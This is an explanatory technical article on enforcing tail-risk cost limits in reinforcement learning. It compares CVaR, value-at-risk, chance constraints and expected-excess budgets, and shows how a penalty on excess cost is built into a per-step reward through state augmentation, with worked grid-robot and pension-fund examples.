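# Conditional value-at-risk constraints in reinforcement learning: enforcing a tail-risk budget through a penalty

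## What is a tail-risk constraint in reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In many tasks the actions also carry a cost that the designer wants to limit, such as damage to a robot or time spent too close to an obstacle. Most methods limit the average cost, but a tail-risk constraint limits the cost of the bad cases, for example the mean cost over the worst 5% of runs. The usual measure for this is conditional value-at-risk, which comes from finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* developed a technique for minimising it over a portfolio of investments. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists uses in robot motion planning, medical treatment and inventory control.

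### The decision process and its costs

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state and action, and the probability of each next state after the agent acts. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

For example, a robot might have to cross a grid of cells to reach a goal. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar test environment. The state is the robot's current cell, and the actions are moves to neighbouring cells. The robot gains 100 points when it reaches the goal and loses 1 point at every step. Occasionally (with probability 0.05 in the paper) it makes a random move instead of the one it chose. Some cells are hazardous, and each step in one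 does 1 unit of damage.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run of the task, from the starting cell until the robot reaches the goal or runs out of time. Since the robot sometimes slips, one and the same policy produces many different episodes, some cheap and some costly. Two totals describe each of them:

- the discounted reward, Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t), where r(s_t, a_t) is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less;
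- the trajectory cost, D = Σ d(s_t), where d(s_t) is the damage at step t.

Jiang and colleagues discount the reward but not the cost. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a wheeled robot among obstacles. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) explain in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* that the cost is left undiscounted because in many engineering applications a future threat matters as much as a present one.

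### A limit on the average cost

A constrained Markov decision process adds the cost function and a limit c to the model. In its most common form the problem is

maximise E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)] over all policies, subject to E[D] ≤ c,

where E stands for the average over the episodes that the policy produces. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace the popularity of this form to its fit with the reward objective. Expected cost has the same structure as expected reward. If both use the same discount factor, reward minus a multiple of cost is simply another reward function, and ordinary algorithms can maximise it.

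The occupancy measure makes the shared structure explicit. It records how often, in expectation, a policy visits each pair of state and action. Write ρ_t(s, a) for the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t. Then

E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)] = Σ_t Σ_{s,a} γ^t ρ_t(s, a) r(s, a)  and  E[D] = Σ_t Σ_{s,a} ρ_t(s, a) d(s).

Both expressions are linear in ρ. (Chow and colleagues sum the probabilities over all steps to get one number per pair; separate counts for each step are more convenient when only the reward is discounted.) If the robot spends an average of two steps per episode on hazardous cells, its expected cost is 2, whether it spends two steps there in every episode or forty steps in one episode out of twenty and none in the rest.

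This insensitivity is the weakness of the average limit. Suppose the robot can take either of two routes and there is no discounting. The gravel route takes 30 steps and always crosses two hazardous cells, so D = 2 in every episode. The ridge route takes 12 steps and usually causes no damage, but in one episode out of twenty the robot falls into a pit and needs 40 more steps to climb out, each causing 1 unit of damage.

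| Route | Distribution of D | Mean of D | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel | 2 in every episode | 2 | 70 |
| Ridge | 0 with probability 0.95, 40 with probability 0.05 | 2 | 86 |

With c = 2 both routes are allowed, and the agent takes the ridge because it gives more reward. A limit on the mean can even favour the more dangerous option. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) describes a car with two paths to its goal, one of which has a lower average cost but a longer tail of very costly trips. That path is better by average cost, although it leads to a catastrophic total cost more often.

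A limit on expected damage can still let individual episodes exceed that limit, as an example in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows. At each step, the agent may go left, which earns 1 unit of reward and does 1 unit of damage, or go right and stop. If expected damage is limited to c, the optimal policy goes left with probability c/(1 + c) each time. For c = 5, damage averages exactly 5, but the probability of going left at least six times is (5/6)^6, so about 33% of episodes have more than 5 units of damage.

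Trained agents show the same gap. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, ran the final policies of several standard algorithms for 100 episodes each on simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25. On a navigation task, policies from constrained policy optimisation, a widely used method for average limits, had a mean cost of 19, but their ten worst episodes in a hundred averaged 139. On a pushing task, another method had a mean of 8 and a tail average of 76. Both sets of policies earned little reward, so they were poor even apart from their tail costs. Most of the policies that earned a high reward in navigation broke the average limit. The tail figures rest on ten episodes per run and three training runs per method, so their exact size is uncertain, but they show that a policy can meet the average limit while its worst episodes average several times that limit.

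### Limits that look beyond the average

The most severe alternative is a limit that no episode may break:

P(D ≤ c) = 1.

Jiang and colleagues suggest this constraint for an electric car that must not run out of charge before it reaches a charging station. *Saute RL* (2022) describes it as much stronger than a limit on the average or on conditional value-at-risk. It may be too strong for the robot. If random slips can carry the robot through hazardous cells, enough slips in a row will break the limit under any policy, so no policy can satisfy the constraint.

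A chance constraint tolerates violations but caps their probability:

P(D > c) ≤ 1 − α.

Here α is a confidence level. With α = 0.95, at most one episode in twenty may cost more than c. This chance constraint is equivalent to a limit on value-at-risk, VaR_α(D) ≤ c. The value-at-risk VaR_α(D) is the α-quantile of the cost distribution, the smallest number z for which D ≤ z with probability at least α. Jung and colleagues use the quantile form and point out that a quantile is not an expectation, so the policy gradient theorem, the standard formula for improving a policy from sampled episodes, does not apply to it directly.

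Another problem is that a chance constraint counts violations but ignores their size. At α = 0.95, the ridge route has a value-at-risk of 0, because 95% of its episodes have zero cost, whereas the gravel route has a value-at-risk of 2. A designer who compared the routes by VaR_0.95 would call the ridge safer, even if the fall had a cost of 4,000 units instead of 40.

Conditional value-at-risk, CVaR_α(D), repairs this. It is the mean of D over the worst 1 − α share of outcomes, and the corresponding limit is

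CVaR_α(D) ≤ c.

At α = 0.95, the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is 2 for the gravel route and 40 for the ridge. At α = 0, CVaR equals the ordinary mean, and as α approaches 1, it approaches the worst cost that can occur. So a designer can choose α to limit anything from the average cost to the worst case.

CVaR is never smaller than VaR at the same level. Jung and colleagues note that a policy with CVaR_α(D) ≤ c therefore satisfies the chance constraint, but that the converse does not hold. Such a policy also satisfies the average limit, because the mean of the worst cases cannot be lower than the mean of all cases. Tangri and Calliess (2026) report in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that finance often favours CVaR because it is a tractable and conservative bound on VaR. CVaR also has the advantage of being a coherent measure of risk, which VaR is not. Coherence requires, among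 other properties, that the risk of two costs taken together never exceeds the sum of their separate risks.

Whether a designer should limit the probability of bad losses or their average size depends on the harm. Jung and colleagues contrast an insurer, who needs the average size of bad losses to set a premium, with the maker of a self-driving car, who needs to guarantee a probability of accident. If every violation is equally fatal, its size doesn't matter and the chance constraint is the natural choice. If damage accumulates, as it does for the robot, the designer needs a measure that takes size into account.

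### VaR and CVaR on ten episodes

Take a policy with ten equally likely outcomes, in order of cost:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 12 |

The mean cost is 2. For α = 0.8, eight of the ten outcomes cost 2 or less and only seven cost less than 2, so VaR_0.8 = 2. The worst 20% are the outcomes 4 and 12, so CVaR_0.8 = 8. With c = 2, the policy exactly meets the average limit and the chance constraint, but its CVaR is four times the limit. It also violates the limit on every individual episode. If the last outcome cost 50 instead of 12, VaR_0.8 would remain 2 while CVaR_0.8 would rise to 27.

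When the tail share includes only part of an outcome's probability, the mean counts only that part. For α = 0.85, the worst 15% consists of all of the outcome 12, with probability 0.10, and half of the outcome 4, with probability 0.05. The mean of this share is (0.10 × 12 + 0.05 × 4) / 0.15, or about 9.3. Krokhmal, Uryasev and Palmquist, in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, state the general rule that CVaR is a weighted average of VaR and the losses above it. Here VaR_0.85 = 4 has weight one third and 12 has weight two thirds. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes this as splitting the atom of probability at the VaR value.

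Shorter definitions give wrong answers on such tables. Jung and colleagues define CVaR as the mean of D given that D is at least VaR_α, which is correct for the continuous distributions they assume. On the table at α = 0.8, this definition averages the outcomes 2, 4 and 12 and gives 6, but the correct value is 8.

A formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev, which both Chow and colleagues and He and colleagues use as their definition, handles every case:

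CVaR_α(D) = min over ν of { ν + E[(D − ν)^+] / (1 − α) }.

The notation (x)^+ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, so E[(D − ν)^+] is the average amount by which the cost D exceeds a trial threshold ν, counting 0 when it doesn't. On the table with α = 0.8, ν = 0 gives 0 + 2/0.2 = 10 and ν = 5 gives 5 + 0.7/0.2 = 8.5. Every ν from 2 to 4, including VaR_0.8 = 2, gives the minimum, 8.

The meaning of α varies between papers. Here α is always the confidence level, so the tail has probability 1 − α. Tetteh and Fleming use α for the tail share, so their CVaR_0.1 is CVaR_0.9 here. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) calls its parameter ε a confidence level but uses it as the tail share. Chow and colleagues' formula matches the convention used here, although a sentence beside it refers to the worst α-fraction of losses. A reader who mistakes a confidence level of 0.95 for the tail share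 would average almost the whole distribution and get a number close to the mean.

A narrow tail is hard to measure. At α = 0.99, a sample of 100 episodes contains only one from the tail. Tangri and Calliess show that estimators that count violations and estimators of CVaR both break down when violations are very rare.

### A budget or a weight

A designer can limit cost in two ways. One is to set a constraint with a budget, the largest amount of risk the policy may carry, and have the algorithm find the best policy within it. The other is to subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to the cost multiplied by a fixed weight.

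The Lagrangian connects them. For the average limit it is the function

L(π, μ) = E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)] − μ (E[D] − c),

where π is the policy and μ ≥ 0 is the multiplier. An algorithm of this type looks for a policy that makes L as large as possible while μ makes it as small as possible. In practice it alternates. It improves the policy a little for the current μ, then raises μ if the measured cost is above c and lowers it, though never below zero, if the cost is under c. The multiplier acts as a price that rises until the agent complies. Chow and colleagues put CVaR in the place of E[D] and apply the same scheme to the tail. With neural networks the scheme carries no guarantee that the final policy meets the limit, as Tetteh and Fleming point out for the average version.

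A penalty weight λ, by contrast, stays fixed while the agent learns. In the version that matters most for tail risk, the agent pays only for cost above the threshold, and its objective becomes

E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)] − λ E[(D − c)^+].

With c = 2 and λ = 3, an episode with 12 units of damage loses 30 points and an episode with 2 units loses nothing. This penalised problem is easier to run than a constrained one because the algorithm only has to maximise a single quantity. The drawback is that the designer sets a weight, while safety requirements normally specify an amount of damage. The weight fixes how many points the robot loses per unit of excess damage, but the amount of excess damage that the best policy still accepts depends on how many points the risky routes offer. Jiang and colleagues prove an upper bound on that amount for every positive weight, which partly answers the question of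 what budget a given weight enforces.

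## How does a limit on expected excess differ from a limit on CVaR?

A penalty on cost above a threshold acts on the average excess over all episodes, E[(D − c)^+], or expected excess for short. Instead of setting a weight, a designer can limit it directly:

E[(D − c)^+] ≤ β,

where β is the budget. Jiang and colleagues call this a CVaR constraint when they define it, and later credit it more cautiously with "a CVaR intuition". The name is partly right. A policy that meets the limit has a bounded CVaR at every confidence level, but the bound lies above c, and two policies with the same expected excess can have very different CVaRs.

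For a CVaR limit, the designer chooses a share of episodes, such as the worst 5%, and the cost at which that share begins depends on the policy. An expected-excess limit has no α because the designer instead chooses the cost above which excess is counted, leaving the share of episodes above it to vary with the policy.

Expected excess is also not the average overrun among the episodes that violate the threshold. It is that average multiplied by the probability of a violation:

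E[(D − c)^+] = P(D > c) × E[D − c | D > c].

If 1% of episodes exceed the threshold, by 10 units on average, the expected excess is 0.1.

### Why the minimum lies at the quantile

The formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev connects the two measures, because it contains an expected excess. CVaR_α(D) is the minimum over ν of

F(ν) = ν + E[(D − ν)^+] / (1 − α).

Raising ν by a small amount ε increases the first term by ε. It also reduces the excess by ε in every episode that costs more than ν, so the second term falls by ε P(D > ν)/(1 − α). The slope of F is therefore

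1 − P(D > ν)/(1 − α).

When more than a fraction 1 − α of episodes have a cost D above ν, the slope of F is negative, so raising ν lowers F. When a smaller fraction do, the slope is positive. F first reaches its minimum at the smallest ν for which P(D > ν) ≤ 1 − α, which is VaR_α(D). MIT OpenCourseWare's *Chance Constrained Optimization*, a set of lecture slides, finds the same minimizer for continuous distributions by setting the derivative to zero.

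The earlier table of ten equally likely outcomes (five of 0, two of 1, then 2, 4 and 12) shows how the slope changes at α = 0.8. For ν between 1 and 2, three of the ten outcomes exceed ν, so the slope is 1 − 0.3/0.2 = −0.5. Between 2 and 4, only two exceed ν and the slope is 0, which is why every ν in that range gave the same minimum. Between 4 and 12, the slope is 0.5. For distributions without jumps, Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that the minimising values of ν form a closed interval with VaR at its left end. A later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, derives the properties of CVaR for discrete distributions as well.

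At ν = VaR_α(D), the formula gives the mean of the tail, the worst 1 − α share of outcomes. Each outcome in the tail equals VaR plus its excess over VaR, and dividing E[(D − VaR)^+] by 1 − α gives the average excess in the tail. An outcome exactly at VaR has no excess, so the formula holds without a special rule even when only part of that outcome's probability belongs to the tail.

### The CVaR bound that a budget implies

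CVaR is the minimum of F, so F(ν) is at least as large as CVaR for any ν. Setting ν = c gives

CVaR_α(D) ≤ c + E[(D − c)^+]/(1 − α) ≤ c + β/(1 − α).

With c = 4, β = 0.1 and α = 0.95, the bound is 4 + 0.1/0.05 = 6. The same budget gives a bound for every α, but the bound weakens quickly as the tail narrows, rising to 14 at α = 0.99 and 104 at α = 0.999. The first inequality is an equality whenever c is an α-quantile of D, because ν = c then reaches the minimum.

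A designer can also use the bound in reverse. To guarantee that CVaR_α(D) ≤ k for some target k, it is enough to choose a threshold c below k and set

β = (1 − α)(k − c).

For k = 6 and α = 0.95, the budget is 0.1 at a threshold of 4 and 0.05 at a threshold of 5.

Satisfying any one of these pairs is enough to meet the CVaR limit, but no particular pair is required. For example, a policy whose cost is exactly 5.9 in every episode has a CVaR of 5.9, within the target of 6, but its expected excess over 4 is 1.9, nineteen times the budget. The same policy has no excess over a threshold of 5.9, so it meets the corresponding budget of 0.005.

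In general, CVaR_α(D) ≤ k holds exactly when at least one threshold ν satisfies

E[(D − ν)^+] ≤ (1 − α)(k − ν).

Chow and colleagues prove this equivalence. If a policy meets the CVaR limit, then ν = VaR_α(D) satisfies the inequality. Conversely, if some ν satisfies it, then F(ν) ≤ k, and CVaR is at most F(ν), so the policy meets the limit. A CVaR limit is thus an expected-excess limit whose threshold may differ from policy to policy and whose budget shrinks as the threshold rises.

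A designer who knew the best policy's VaR in advance could therefore fix c at that value, set β by the formula above, and obtain the same best reward as under the CVaR limit. This value is unknown before training, so algorithms for true CVaR limits learn ν together with the policy.

### What a fixed threshold misses

Suppose c = 4 and one policy often exceeds the threshold by a little, while another exceeds it very rarely but by a lot.

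| Overruns | Distribution of D | Expected excess over 4 | CVaR_0.9 | CVaR_0.95 | CVaR_0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and small | 4 with probability 0.9, 5 with probability 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rare and large | 4 with probability 0.999, 104 with probability 0.001 | 0.1 | 5 | 6 | 14 |

Both policies use the full budget of 0.1. At α = 0.95, the worst 5% of the first policy's episodes all cost 5. The worst 5% of the second policy's episodes include a cost of 104, with probability 0.001, and a cost of 4, with probability 0.049. Their mean cost is (0.001 × 104 + 0.049 × 4)/0.05 = 6, the highest value the bound allows. A limit of 5.5 on CVaR_0.95 would permit the first policy and exclude the second, but any budget on expected excess over 4 would either permit both or exclude both.

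CVaR has a similar weakness within the tail it averages. At α = 0.9 the two policies have the same CVaR, because CVaR is the mean cost of the worst 10% of outcomes and does not depend on how the cost is spread among them. The designer has to choose α high enough for CVaR to distinguish the policy with the rare disaster from the other.

Someone who prefers fixed thresholds can add a second one. The limit E[(D − 14)^+] ≤ 0.01 excludes the policy with rare large overruns, because its expected excess over 14 is 0.001 × 90 = 0.09, but allows the other policy. Krokhmal and colleagues similarly impose CVaR limits at several confidence levels to shape the distribution of profits and losses.

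Expected excess also ignores every cost below c. A policy that always costs 4 and a policy that always costs 0 both have zero excess, but their CVaRs are 4 and 0. Because CVaR includes low costs in the tail average, a policy can also meet a CVaR limit while exceeding the expected-excess budget. Let D be 0 with probability 0.999 and 200 with probability 0.001. Its CVaR_0.95 is 0.2/0.05 = 4, because 49 of every 50 tail episodes cost 0 and lower the average. This policy meets a CVaR limit of 4, but its expected excess over 4 is 0.196, almost twice the budget of 0.1.

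A CVaR limit also restricts the expected excess somewhat. If costs are never negative and CVaR_α(D) ≤ c, then at most a fraction 1 − α of episodes have costs above c, and together those episodes contribute at most (1 − α)c to the mean cost. The expected excess is therefore below (1 − α)c, which is 0.2 in this example.

### From excess to the probability of a violation

A budget on expected excess also limits how often large overruns can happen. In every episode with D ≥ c + t, for some positive t, the excess is at least t. Such episodes alone contribute at least t × P(D ≥ c + t) to the expected excess, so

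P(D ≥ c + t) ≤ β/t.

This bound is Markov's inequality applied to the excess. With β = 0.1, at most 10% of episodes can exceed the threshold by 1 or more, at most 1% by 10 or more, and at most 0.1% by 100 or more. The two policies in the table reach the bound at t = 1 and t = 100, so no tighter bound holds for all distributions.

The inequality does not limit how often very small overruns occur. A policy with D = 4.1 in every episode has an expected excess of only 0.1 but exceeds the threshold every time. The grid robot is an exception because its damage comes in whole units. If c is also a whole number, every violation is an overrun of at least 1, so P(D > c) ≤ β.

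Unlike a limit on expected excess, a CVaR limit implies the chance constraint P(D > c) ≤ 1 − α, which limits how often D exceeds c, however small the excess. If D exceeded c in more than a share 1 − α of the episodes, it would exceed c in all of the worst 1 − α share, and the mean over that share, which is the CVaR, would be above c too.

Meeting a chance constraint does not guarantee meeting a CVaR limit, because a chance constraint does not limit the size of a violation. Even if no episode can cost more than 50, a policy may cost 50 in 5% of its episodes and still meet the chance constraint, with a CVaR_0.95 of 50.

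### The integrated chance constraint

The limit on expected excess is older than its use in reinforcement learning. It comes from stochastic programming, the branch of optimisation in which some of the data are random when the decision has to be made. Klein Haneveld, Streutker and van der Vlerk (2009), in *An ALM model for pension funds using integrated chance constraints*, trace the name "integrated chance constraint" to a work by Klein Haneveld from 1986. The name refers to an identity, which for costs reads

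E[(D − c)^+] = ∫ from c to ∞ of P(D > u) du.

A chance constraint at level u limits P(D > u). The expected excess over c is the integral of this probability over all levels u above c. For the two policies in the table, the integral is the area of a rectangle, which is 0.1 high and 1 wide for the frequent small overruns and 0.001 high and 100 wide for the rare large ones. Both areas are 0.1, so a single budget, which limits only the area, allows both policies or neither.

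Klein Haneveld and colleagues apply the constraint to Dutch pension funds, where the harmful quantity is a shortfall of assets. The regulator wants the funding ratio, assets divided by liabilities, to stay above some level next year with high reliability. This requirement translates directly into a chance constraint, for example a probability of at most 5% that the ratio falls below 105%. Klein Haneveld and colleagues object that a chance constraint ignores the size of the shortfall, which matters to a pension fund, and that it is hard to compute with.

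A chance constraint is hard to compute with because it counts the scenarios in which the fund falls short. With a finite list of scenarios, it needs a variable for each one that equals 1 if the fund falls short and 0 otherwise. The feasible decisions may then form a nonconvex set, so a mixture of two acceptable decisions can be unacceptable. An integrated chance constraint uses continuous variables instead, which leaves only linear constraints. Each scenario's variable must be at least as large as the shortfall in that scenario, and the probability-weighted sum of the variables may not exceed β.

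*Integrated chance constraints*, by Klein Haneveld and van der Vlerk, describes the resulting convex feasible sets explicitly for discrete distributions and uses the description to derive an algorithm. The full description needs one linear constraint for every non-empty subset of the scenarios, which is roughly 10^300 constraints for 1,000 scenarios. But Klein Haneveld and colleagues report that the algorithm found the optimum of a small example after generating nine constraints.

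Rockafellar and Uryasev remark in their original CVaR paper that integrated chance constraints may serve the same purpose as CVaR. According to Klein Haneveld and colleagues, the two differ in how the threshold is set. The modeller chooses it beforehand in an integrated chance constraint, whereas the optimisation determines it in a CVaR-type constraint. They consider the fixed threshold easier to implement. This advantage carries over to reinforcement learning, because an episode's excess over a fixed c depends on that episode alone, while whether it belongs to the worst 5% depends on all the other episodes the policy produces.

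### Choosing between the limits

A fixed threshold suits problems where something outside the optimisation determines where harm begins. For the pension fund, the regulator sets the funding level and the sponsoring company may have to supply the missing money, so the expected shortfall below that level is close to what the company should expect to pay. Similarly, if a robot operator pays for damage above 4 units per run, β limits the expected chargeable damage per run. With β = 0.1, a thousand runs produce at most 100 units of chargeable damage on average. The operator will not care whether this total comes from a hundred small overruns or a single large one, provided they can afford the large one.

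A limit on CVaR is the better choice when no cost level stands out but the designer can say what share of the worst runs matters and how high their average cost may be. It also suits a designer who wants the limit to respond to costs below the expected-excess threshold.

In practice, the budget for expected excess is hard to choose, as Klein Haneveld and colleagues concede. A reliability of 95% has no units and is familiar to pension managers, while a maximum expected shortfall is an amount of money that has to fit the size of the fund. Toukourou and Dufresne (2015) respond by making the budget proportional to the fund's total liabilities, so that the same rule applies to large and small funds.

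A reinforcement-learning designer could likewise express the budget β as a fraction of the threshold c. For c = 4 and β = 0.1, the fraction is 2.5%. If the designer then measures damage in units a tenth as large, the threshold becomes 40 and the budget 1, and the same policies pass. The designer still has to justify the fraction, and one way is to derive it from a CVaR target. If the worst 5% of runs may cause an average damage of 6 and the threshold is 4, the formula β = (1 − α)(k − c) gives a budget of 0.05 × (6 − 4) = 0.1.

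## How is excess cost turned into a penalty on the reward?

The penalty λ(D − c)^+ depends on the total cost of an episode, but reinforcement-learning algorithms learn from a reward at every step. To use a standard algorithm, a designer must therefore split the penalty into per-step amounts that add up to λ(D − c)^+. Jiang and colleagues do this by adding the accumulated cost to the state and penalizing each unit of cost above the threshold at the step where it occurs.

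### Why the agent needs to know its accumulated cost

Suppose c = 4 and the grid robot is in a hazardous cell, which does 1 unit of damage. If the robot has 2 units of damage from earlier steps, this unit brings the total to 3 and causes no excess. If it already has 4, the same unit is excess and should reduce the reward by λ points. The cell and the action are the same in both cases, so a reward that depends only on them cannot apply the right penalty in both.

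The best action can also depend on the damage already taken. Suppose the robot can choose between a shortcut through one last hazardous cell and a safe detour that takes two more steps, which loses 2 points. With λ = 3, a robot with 2 units of damage should take the shortcut and a robot with 4 units should take the detour, but a policy that depends only on the current cell has to act the same way in both cases.

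Standard algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state from the immediate reward and the values of the states that may follow. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, explain that the CVaR of an episode's total reward generally has no such equation in the original states, and that the optimal policy may depend on the whole history. The history matters only through the running total of reward, so adding that total to the state restores the equation. They credit this solution to Bäuerle and Ott (2011). Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, cite a 2011 paper by Xu and Mannor that used a running total for chance constraints.

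For a cost limit, the augmented state is the pair (s_t, c_t), where c_t is the cost accumulated before step t:

c_0 = 0 and c_{t+1} = c_t + d(s_t).

The environment behaves as before. If an action takes the robot from s to s′ with probability p, it takes the pair (s, c_t) to (s′, c_t + d(s)) with the same probability.

Adding the running total of cost, c_t, to the state makes the state space larger. A grid of 64 cells needs a copy of each cell for every value of c_t that the agent has to distinguish. With damage in whole units and a threshold of c = 4, six values are enough (0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and "above 4"), because above the threshold each further unit adds λ to the penalty whatever the total is. This gives 384 states. If costs can take any value, c_t is continuous and a neural network has to generalise across it. Jiang and colleagues report that one of their two algorithms failed a task in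 which a car merges into motorway traffic, and they attribute the failure to the size of the extended state space.

### The three-case reward

On the augmented state, Jiang and colleagues replace the reward r(s_t, a_t) by

- r(s_t, a_t), if c_t + d(s_t) ≤ c;
- r(s_t, a_t) − λ(c_t + d(s_t) − c)/γ^t, if c_t ≤ c and c_t + d(s_t) > c;
- r(s_t, a_t) − λ d(s_t)/γ^t, if c_t > c.

The agent receives no penalty while its total cost stays within the threshold c. At the step that takes the total over c, only the part above c is penalized, and after that all further cost is penalized.

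To see that these charges add up to λ(D − c)^+, note that the objective multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t, which cancels the division by γ^t. Let k be the step at which the total first exceeds c. Costs are never negative, so the total stays above c after step k, and the charges contribute

λ(c_k + d(s_k) − c) + λ Σ_{t>k} d(s_t).

Here c_k + d(s_k) is the cost of all steps up to and including k, and the sum is the cost of all later steps. Together they make D, so the charges come to λ(D − c). In an episode that never exceeds the threshold there is no charge, and (D − c)^+ is also 0. Averaging over episodes gives

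E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)] − λ E[(D − c)^+],

which is exactly the penalised objective. An ordinary algorithm that maximises expected reward can now work on it directly.

Take an episode with costs 3, 0, 2 and 1, a threshold of 4 and γ = 0.9.

| Step t | c_t | d(s_t) | c_t + d(s_t) | Penalty at the step | Contribution to the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
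| 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | λ/γ² ≈ 1.23λ | λ |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 | λ/γ³ ≈ 1.37λ | λ |

The episode's total cost is 6, which is 2 above the threshold of 4, and the two penalties sum to 2λ after discounting. Only one of the 2 units of damage at step 2 is penalized, because the other just brings the total up to the threshold.

The proof assumes that costs are non-negative. Jiang and colleagues say this assumption is harmless because a designer can always add a positive amount to the costs and to the threshold. That works if every episode has the same length. If lengths vary, adding 1 unit per step adds 12 to the cost of a 12-step episode and 30 to that of a 30-step episode, so no single change to the threshold compensates for both.

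A more general rule charges the agent for the change in its excess:

λ[(c_t + d(s_t) − c)^+ − (c_t − c)^+]/γ^t.

With non-negative costs, this is the three-case reward written as a single formula. When the discounted charges are added up, each intermediate excess is added once and subtracted once, so only the final excess (D − c)^+ remains, provided that c is at least 0. The rule also handles negative costs, because the agent gets a refund whenever its excess falls.

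### Why the penalty is divided by γ^t

The limit applies to undiscounted cost, but the algorithm discounts everything in the reward, so the penalty at step t is multiplied by 1/γ^t to cancel the discount. Without this factor, and with γ = 0.99, a unit of excess cost at step 200 would count only about 13% (0.99^200) as much as a unit at the start. The agent could then lower its penalty by postponing excess cost without reducing it.

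The correction makes the raw penalties grow with time. At step 1,000, again with γ = 0.99, a unit of excess carries a raw penalty about 23,000 times as large as at step 0. The two penalties contribute equally to the objective, but a learning algorithm uses the raw values to estimate the reward still to come from the current step. Its estimates therefore cover a very wide range, and a small relative error late in an episode can be much larger than an ordinary reward of a few points.

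The penalty also depends on t, which the pair (s_t, c_t) does not contain. The exact problem therefore needs the step number in the state as well, unless it can be inferred from the total cost. Chow and colleagues describe the optimal policy for a CVaR limit as depending on the time step, the current state and the accumulated cost. If episodes have a fixed maximum length, the designer can avoid the growing penalties by setting γ = 1, although the remaining time can still affect the best action.

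Other methods accept a mismatch. He and colleagues limit the undiscounted cost of an episode, but their network predicts discounted future cost, a surrogate that is easier to learn. Moghimi and Ávila Pires likewise combine discounted predictions with an undiscounted running total. They also tried the theoretically consistent version, which divides the running total by γ at every step, but it performed substantially worse than all their other variants. They suggest that the division inflates early costs, which spreads the augmented states over a wider range. They have no theory yet to justify the mixed version.

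### A single penalty at the end

The whole penalty can also come at the end of the episode. Chow and colleagues do this with an augmented process that tracks a remaining allowance s instead of the accumulated cost. The allowance starts at a trial threshold ν and becomes (s − d)/γ after each step with cost d. When the episode ends, the penalty is λ(−s)^+/(1 − α).

This process uses discounted cost. Write J = Σ γ^t d(s_t) for the discounted total of an episode with T steps. The final allowance is (ν − J)/γ^T, and since the final payment is itself discounted by γ^T, it contributes

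λ(J − ν)^+/(1 − α)

to the objective. The division by 1 − α comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR.

For the undiscounted cost D, the allowance starts at c and falls by d(s_t) at each step. The final penalty is λ(−s)^+/γ^T, where s is the allowance left at the end. In the four-step example, the allowance goes from 4 to 1, 1, −1 and −2, and the final penalty is 2λ/γ⁴, which is worth 2λ after discounting. If the costs in that episode were also discounted, their total would be about 5.35 and the excess only 1.35.

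The allowance and the accumulated cost contain the same information, since s = c − c_t in the undiscounted version. A terminal penalty and the three-case reward therefore give every policy the same expected total reward, so they have the same optimal policies. The terminal penalty is harder to learn from, because an agent may cross the threshold at step 10 and receive the penalty only at step 200, when it is hard to tell which actions caused it.

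Muni and colleagues address this delay for the CVaR of total reward. In their formulation a running balance z starts at a trial value and collects the rewards, and the terminal form charges the final shortfall below zero. They replace it by a reward at every step,

z_− − (r + z)_−,

where x_− is the size of x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. This is the change in the shortfall, just as the three-case reward charges the change in the excess.

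The terminal form also causes a problem in tasks without a last step. Muni and colleagues prove that repeated Bellman updates then have only one bounded solution, which gives every state the value 0 and so can't guide the agent. In their per-step version, the only bounded solution is the correct values. They tested this version on a small grid with craters, where the learned policies had a better CVaR than a risk-neutral policy when the tail share was small.

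Even the three-case reward gives the agent no signal before the cost crosses the threshold. If violations are rare, the agent has few penalties to learn from, whichever form of penalty the designer chooses.

### Penalties on the whole cost and on the violation

Jiang and colleagues' main formulation penalizes more than the excess. At the crossing step the penalty is λ(c_t + d(s_t))/γ^t, with c no longer subtracted, and afterwards it is λd(s_t)/γ^t as before. An episode above the threshold therefore loses λD in total, which is the excess penalty λ(D − c) plus a fixed penalty of λc for exceeding the threshold.

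The fixed charge makes the penalty jump at the threshold. With c = 4 and λ = 3, an episode with cost 4 loses nothing, while an episode with cost 5 loses 15 points, 12 of them for crossing the threshold. The excess penalty would subtract only 3 points. The whole-cost penalty therefore controls a mixture of how often and how far the agent exceeds the threshold, and does not correspond to a limit on expected excess alone. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) distinguishes the two penalties and relates only the modified one to "excess-loss constraints".

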